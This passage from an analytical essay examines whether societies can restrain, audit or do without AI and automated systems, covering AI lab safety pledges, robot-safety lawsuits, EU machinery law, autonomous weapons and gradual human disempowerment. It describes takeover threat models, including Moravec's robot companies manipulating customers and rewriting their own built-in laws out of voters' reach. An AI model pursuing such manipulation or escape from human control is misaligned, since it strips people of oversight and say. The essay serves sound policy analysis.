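Biologists have come closer to passing such a test. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading researchers asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, they all did, until scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules seven months later. But few laboratories could do the experiments, most depended on public grants, and none had a product ready to sell.

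### Pledges and penalties

Before the pauses, Anthropic had weakened its promise to make them. Its safety policy had committed it to stop developing more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that a new version in February removed this pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the release game, this amounts to promising to wait only when it would lose little by waiting. That policy is rational for a firm that expects the other one to release, so it is the best evidence that AI companies see themselves as playing something like that game.

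In September Amodei proposed a way out of it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* calls for outside evaluators inside each company, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to bringing in evaluators without waiting for anyone else. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and promised that OpenAI would do the same. The evaluators can tell others what a company is doing with its unreleased models, which firms need to know if they are to wait for one another, but they don't penalise the company. Neither Amodei nor Altman has committed to slowing down by any particular amount. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns, implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

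Penalties that apply to every firm would normally come from a government, and OpenAI itself called for mandatory national rules in September. The American government chose a voluntary agreement instead. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits each company to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but no court can enforce it. On the same day he vowed never to "stifle" AI, and a few days earlier he had said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

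The accord could still help. Honest auditors would make secret shortcuts harder, and a company that signed in public would be embarrassed to break its word. But the embarrassment will deter a company only if it outweighs the gain from going first. Existing laws add little. California's Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, mostly for failing to publish or report required information, and a company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in that much in less than half an hour.

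The companies have been willing to stop for days or weeks after a frightening incident, at some cost, and sometimes to cancel a release. They have yet to show that they would stop for long while others continued, and Anthropic has said that it might not.

### Robots and the people who test them

Restraint within a company depends on whether its managers listen to the people who test its machines. Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at Figure AI, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He claims that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns, and that it had disregarded several of his proposals because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly.

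Thubron reports more of the allegations in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*. Gruendel says he warned the chief executive and the chief engineer that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. He says one had malfunctioned and cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a refrigerator's steel door. He also says he prepared a safety plan to show two possible investors, and that the company "gutted" it in the month the investment closed. Ngo (2025) reports in *Engineer says he was fired* that the funding round valued Figure at $39 billion.

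Figure says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations are false. The timing may matter in court because, according to the law firm DDG, California law presumes retaliation when an employer dismisses somebody within 90 days of a complaint about working conditions. Figure can rebut that presumption by proving it had another reason. A year later the case appears to be unresolved, so nobody outside the company can say which account is true.

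If Gruendel is right, his case differs from Challenger because the managers knew about a danger and hid it, and buyers had no way of seeing it. Devin Kim, a former engineer at xAI, makes a similar claim in a lawsuit from June 2026. The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* reports that, by Kim's account, Elon Musk expected proper safety testing at xAI but Kim's supervisor ignored this. Kim says the supervisor then fired him just before he was due to present on safety to the leadership. xAI did not immediately comment. We can't tell from these two lawsuits how common such conflicts are, because engineers whose managers listen to them have no reason to sue.

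### What European law requires

Outside inspection reduces the need to trust a manufacturer's managers. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires it for some machines that learn. Manufacturers may assess most machinery themselves, but a European Parliament summary lists six categories that an independent body must assess, including vehicle lifts and the guards on drive shafts. Two of the categories are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function, and machines with such systems built in.

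The rule is much narrower because it covers only learned models that perform a "safety function". Suppose a robot arm uses one learned model to decide how to pick up a box and another to recognise people and stop the arm when they come close. The second performs a safety function, so an independent body has to examine it. If the manufacturer replaced it with a light curtain, this requirement would no longer apply, even though a learned model still moved the arm. So the law gives manufacturers a reason to prefer simple safety devices that engineers can check.

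The meaning of "self-evolving" is less clear. Most models stop learning before they go on sale, so a manufacturer might argue that they no longer evolve. *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery*, by the product-testing company Intertek, takes the broader view that a model with fixed parameters may still count if its training lets it respond flexibly to new inputs. If authorities took the narrower view, the rule would not cover most of the machine-learning systems that recognise people.

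The regulation also bars control systems with self-evolving behaviour from taking a machine beyond its defined task and movement space. Software that performs a safety function must record its safety decisions, and the manufacturer must be able to correct the machine at any time.

The EU's AI Act has separate requirements for high-risk systems, such as risk management and human oversight, which would also have applied directly to AI safety components in machines. Before they took effect, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 removed machinery from their direct scope to avoid duplication. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. In the meantime, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act to demonstrate compliance.

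Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that workers will have to wait two years for protections specific to AI, and that standards can't replace those protections because standards are not law. The delay is real, but keeping machinery under the AI Act would not have brought the protections in sooner, because the amending law also postponed that act's requirements for AI in products until August 2028. The Machinery Regulation's rules on self-evolving systems still start in January 2027. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the protection workers eventually get will depend on what the Commission writes.

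### Weapons and the speed of an opponent

The release game is harsher for military planners, because a side that waits may lose a war. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets based on what its sensors detect, without a person choosing each target. Most governments say that people should keep control of such weapons, and many support the idea of meaningful human control, but an opponent's actions can make that control a military disadvantage.

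Suppose 20 drones reach a ship within a minute. An officer who needs 10 seconds to check each target can approve six shots in that time, so 14 drones get through. If the ship's computer is allowed to fire without approval, it can engage all 20. A navy therefore has a strong reason to automate, even if it would rather have an officer approve every shot. Its opponent then has a reason to send 40 drones, which makes it even harder for the navy to return to human approval.

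Jamming gives an advantage to the side that relies least on its drone operators. If an opponent blocks the radio link to a drone during the last few hundred metres of its flight, the operator can no longer steer it, but a drone that guides itself can still hit its target.

A person can still decide when a weapon's computer may fire, in which area and at what kind of target. This resembles supervisory control, and it works if the computer can tell targets apart. On 23 March 2003 an American Patriot battery near the Iraqi border shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members, after its computer classified the jet as an incoming missile. The battery's crew could have held fire, but they had very little time to decide and the computer indicated that they were under attack.

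The argument from speed is strongest for defence against incoming weapons. An attacker who plans to bomb a bridge chooses the moment and usually has time for a person to check the target. American policy reflects this difference. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each target.

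A US Defense Department directive requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces use them. It exempts some systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they do not select people as targets. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in case of urgent military need. The policy restrains the military by making senior officials accountable for the weapons they approve, but a government can loosen its own policy whenever it thinks a war requires this.

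A treaty would be harder to abandon and bind both sides. Countries have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons that are especially cruel or indiscriminate. By November 2026 a group of government experts had drafted "elements for an instrument" that could have been the basis for negotiations. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch urged governments to negotiate a treaty within one year that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

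A week of UN talks on killer robots in Geneva ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to make it binding, as WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

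The convention has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any of them can block a proposal. Even if each had only a 1% chance of objecting, independently of the others, a proposal would pass 28% of the time. The countries that want a treaty could write one elsewhere by majority vote, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither of those treaties. The landmine ban still led most of the world to give up the weapon, but it has weakened where members feel most threatened. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left it, citing the danger from Russia.

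## Dependence on the machines

A government or company that is willing to give up a machine must also be able to manage without it, or it would not dare to switch the machine off. The eighth premise in the case for confidence is that if the machines went wrong, people could do the work themselves, or go without it, until engineers had fixed the problem.

People can lose control of machines even when every machine obeys them. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims a week and a program settles 100 of them. A fault then wastes $20 on each claim the program handles, or $2,000 a week. The clerks can settle those 100 claims on overtime for $10 each, so the manager switches the program off.

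Some years later the program settles 900 claims a week, because it is cheaper than clerks, and the company has not replaced the clerks who left. The same fault would now waste $18,000 a week. But the remaining clerks can take on only 50 extra claims, and each unsettled claim costs the company $100. A week without the program would therefore cost

50 × $10 + 850 × $100 = $85,500

The manager leaves the faulty program running. Each handover saved money, but most of the clerks have now gone, and those who stayed are probably out of practice, like Bainbridge's plant operators. The manager still has the authority to stop the program, and the switch still works, but the office can no longer do the work without it.

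### Butler and Joy

The novelist Samuel Butler made an early version of this argument in *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He described machines as a new form of life that people were breeding, and he expected people to end up as the machines' domestic animals. The machines would treat them kindly, because they would need people to build, feed and repair them.

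Butler's remedy was to destroy every machine at once. If that was impossible, he wrote, then "our servitude has commenced in good earnest". This test is too strict, because people can't do without farms either, and farms don't control them. A more useful test is whether people can still refuse a particular machine when they have good reason to.

In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), Butler imagined a country that had followed most of his advice. A scholar persuaded its people to destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years, a limit they reached by haggling, and the civil war that followed killed half the population. The scholar did not want to destroy every tool because he thought people would die out within six weeks without any. Another Erewhonian writer replied that machines are extra limbs, so relying on a spade is no more sinister than relying on an arm. That is a fair answer about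 spades, but it applies less well to machines that someone else owns and updates.

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, revived the subject in *Why the future doesn’t need us* (2000). The essay's main passage about dependence is a quotation. Joy had found it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and only when he turned the page did he learn that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy considered Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning, which goes like this:

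1. Machines' decisions bring better results than people's, so people let machines make more of them.
2. Society grows more complex, until people can no longer make the decisions that keep it running.
3. People then can't turn the machines off, because doing so "would amount to suicide".

In Kaczynski's account, nobody seizes power or deliberately gives it away. The second step of his argument needs more support than he offered, since people could choose to keep some systems simple and accept the lost efficiency. Whether they would do so is much the same question as whether a company would hold back a profitable machine.

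Joy raised the problem with Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer, who answered that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Hillis meant this as reassurance, but Kaczynski expected people to lose control in the same way. Brown and Duguid replied to Joy by recalling the 1950s, when enthusiasts expected a nuclear power plant in every home and pessimists expected a nuclear apocalypse. Their example is a good reason to distrust Joy's forecasts about particular inventions, but it matters less for dependence, which can grow with ordinary technology.

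### Moravec's robot companies

Joy was also troubled to find support for Kaczynski's reasoning in the work of Hans Moravec, a leading roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec expected machines to succeed humanity and was cheerful about it. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), he predicted robots with human-level reasoning by 2040, then companies that robots would run without any human staff. He proposed several ways to keep such companies under human law:

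1. Only people can vote, however intelligent the robots become.
2. Voters tax the companies and live on the proceeds, as a pension that eventually starts at birth.
3. Engineers build corporate law into each company's motives, so that it has no wish to cheat.
4. "Police" clauses make law-abiding companies act together against any that break the law.
5. Antitrust clauses make a company split up when it grows too large.

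Moravec's plan is more detailed than most of its time and relies on more than one safeguard. He still expected robot companies to find "creative interpretations" of their built-in laws, and in a 1995 interview collected by Elon University, he acknowledged that a malfunction could produce a rogue corporation.

The plan's larger weakness is in its first safeguard, because the voters who are supposed to control the companies are also their customers. Moravec predicted that companies would study their customers until they could steer them "like adults redirecting toddlers". His safeguards also applied only on Earth. He expected companies in space to rewrite themselves without direction from voters, so that their built-in laws would gradually lose their importance.

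Moravec later predicted an even smaller role for people in business. In *Rise of the Robots*, published in Scientific American in 2008, he foresaw corporations with no human employees or investors. People would still help write the laws that governed these corporations.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest modern version of the argument. It claims that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well because they depend on people to function. Votes and consumer choices help keep them serving people, but much of the pressure comes from this dependence, which is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. If AI can do what people do, the dependence shrinks, even without a machine rebellion or a sudden advance in AI.

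For the economy, the steps are:

1. People earn money mainly by working. Wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of the American economy.
2. They spend it on what they want. Consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, so companies make money by pleasing people.
3. AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most work. Companies that keep human staff lose business to companies that don't, and fewer people bother to train for jobs that they expect to disappear.
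4. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, and unless governments redistribute a great deal, so does people's spending.
5. Companies turn to whoever has the money, which may increasingly mean other automated companies.

In the milder outcome, people live comfortably on dividends or state benefits but have little say in what the economy produces. In the worse one, automated companies outbid them for land and energy, and some people can't afford necessities in an economy that looks rich.

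Culture has always depended on people to hold and spread ideas. A belief that ruins its followers tends to die out with them, which limits the damage. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to produce more of what people read and watch, then to select it for them, and eventually to exchange ideas with one another. A harmful idea could then keep spreading even if it ruined its human followers or had none.

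Their early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting can now make another company's model behave like Sydney. The example is rather weak, because the harm was small and people, not Sydney, posted the conversations.

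Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. If a government gets 80% of its revenue from people's work and spending, a general strike threatens most of its income, so it has to listen to the strikers. If 80% comes from automated companies instead, the same strike threatens only 20%. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can refuse to carry out a cruel order, but a government with automated weapons and offices would depend less on their cooperation.

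Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on a healthy government to correct an unhealthy economy can move the problem from the economy to the state. If the state taxes automated companies and supports everybody, people depend on the state just as it stops depending on them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to oil-rich states that need little tax from their citizens and tend to listen to them less. Moravec had used the oil kingdoms of the Gulf as a hopeful example, because they spread their wealth widely and most of their citizens seemed content. Both descriptions can be true of the same country, and whether it counts as a success depends on how much one minds having no say.

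*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts like this one assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while companies still needed people for a third of the work, those people would still earn wages and could strike. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a gradual loss of control in which many small disruptions weaken society until one critical event sets off a catastrophe. On that view, a good way to look for dependence is to see what happens when a widely used system suddenly stops.

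### The CrowdStrike failure

CrowdStrike sells software that protects computers against attack. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty update that crashed computers running Windows and kept many of them from restarting. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines grounded flights and broadcasters went off the air, according to Malay Mail's *Microsoft says CrowdStrike mayhem took out 8.5 million Windows devices* (2024). TechTarget adds that the failure disrupted hospitals and government agencies, and that the effects lasted into the following week.

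CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that did not fix computers that had already crashed. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* explains that staff had to repair each of these by hand unless they could automate the job. If every repair had taken 15 minutes, the total would have been about 2.1 million hours, or more than 1,000 years of full-time work.

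Most organisations nevertheless recovered quickly. The airline industry was largely back to normal the next day, according to TechCentral.ie's *Microsoft says less than 1% of its systems affected by CrowdStrike failure* (2024). After six days, CrowdStrike said over 97% of the Windows computers running its software were back online. Delta Air Lines, however, cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put the cost at roughly $500 million.

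The fallbacks that worked were simple. British doctors used paper records and wrote prescriptions by hand, and staff at the Indian airline IndiGo wrote out boarding passes. Organisations that used a different company's security software could carry on as usual. Delta struggled mainly because its program for matching crews to flights couldn't keep up with the number of changes. Reassigning thousands of pilots and flight attendants by hand takes far longer than writing boarding passes.

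This is good evidence that societies can manage for a few days without an important system. It is weaker evidence that they could manage for months, because the doctors were waiting for their computers to come back and most of them still knew how to work on paper. The failure also shows that the share of work that machines do is a poor measure of how much people depend on them. Fewer than 1 in 100 Windows computers failed, but this grounded flights on several continents because so many of those computers did jobs that other work depended on.

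### Who writes the code

AI companies are also handing their own work to AI. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure is self-reported, and Anthropic has an interest in a high number because it sells Claude. The figure also excludes the work of deciding what to build and whether to accept the code.

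Even an accurate figure could reflect very different degrees of dependence. Suppose Anthropic's engineers used to write 100 units of code a month. If they still write 100 and Claude adds 400, Claude's share is 80%, and without it the company would return to its old pace. If they now write 20 and Claude writes 80, the share is the same, but without Claude the engineers would have to write five times as much as they do now to maintain the company's current output. In both cases, they would also have to maintain a lot of code that none of them wrote.

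OpenAI's 11-day pause in September suggests that a laboratory can still manage without much of its models' help for a week or two.

### Electricity, competition and the vote

People have relied on electricity and piped water for more than a century without being ruled by them, even though a large city would be in serious trouble after a few days without water. This is a strong objection to Butler, because it shows that people can depend on a machine completely and still control it. They can also prepare for its failure, as hospitals do by keeping generators for power cuts.

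AI differs from a water supply in that people increasingly use it to make decisions. A program that handles welfare claims, for example, may well choose who gets money. Kulveit and colleagues also stress that AI might not depend on people as a water company depends on its customers' payments and its engineers' work. The history of utilities therefore doesn't show what would happen if the dependence ran only one way.

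Competition is another reason for confidence. If a company can move its work from one model to another in an afternoon, no single supplier has much power over it, and a supplier whose model misbehaves will lose customers. Organisations that had chosen CrowdStrike's rivals benefited from this variety. But a company that can choose between suppliers may still be unable to do without all of them. The insurer in the earlier example could have had ten programs to choose from and still been short of clerks. Competition can even deepen this dependence, since an insurer that kept its clerks would have had to charge more than its rivals.

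The strongest objection is that voters and owners keep their legal power whether or not they work. Pensioners are the best example. Few of them have jobs, but they vote, and governments in rich democracies treat them rather well. Norway also stayed democratic as it grew rich on oil. It was already a democracy when it found the oil in 1969, which suggests that institutions that are already strong can survive when a government comes to need its citizens' taxes less.

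Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to become pensioners, and that Norway's government still needs Norwegians to staff its offices and army. About owners, they cite England's landed aristocracy, which lost power to factory owners during the industrial revolution despite its wealth. But it lost that power slowly, and the House of Lords could still block most laws until 1911, so legal power can outlast economic power for generations.

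People could also lose ownership of companies. Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* describes a hypothetical economy in which investment funds that run without people buy companies that run without people, until robots work for robot owners. Today people, or institutions run by people, own almost every company. Legislators could require this to continue, but they would have to act while voters still had the power to insist on it.

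### How to measure dependence

Kulveit and colleagues propose measures for a whole society, including AI's share of the economy (tracked separately from labour and capital), the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to follow. These would be useful, but measuring corporate decisions would first require a rule for when a decision counts as the machine's, since a manager may sign whatever a program recommends.

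A single organisation can measure its own dependence much sooner. It needs to know how long staff would take to restore manual operation, how many of them can do the task unaided, and what a week without the system would cost. If a normal week's work is worth V, staff need T days to get started, and they can then do a fraction c of the work by hand, the cost of the week is roughly

V × (1 − c × (7 − T)/7)

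Suppose a task would take 50 people to do by hand, and a company employs 20, of whom 15 can do it unaided. Those 15 are 75% of the staff but can do only 30% of the work, so c is 30%. If the week's work is worth $1 million and staff need two days to get started, a week without the machines would cost about $786,000. Training the other five would cut the cost to $714,000. Rehearsing until everybody could start within half a day would instead cut it to $721,000.

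A written plan doesn't reveal these numbers reliably, so the organisation has to switch the system off and measure them. Ukraine's power companies faced such a test without warning in December 2015, when hackers opened switches across the grid and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations and closed the switches by hand, restoring power within about six hours. This worked because the substations still had manual switches and the companies still employed people who knew how to use them.

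A useful drill also switches off everything that depends on the same supplier. A hospital may plan to send its patients to the hospital across town when its computers fail, but the plan won't work if the fault is in software that both hospitals use.
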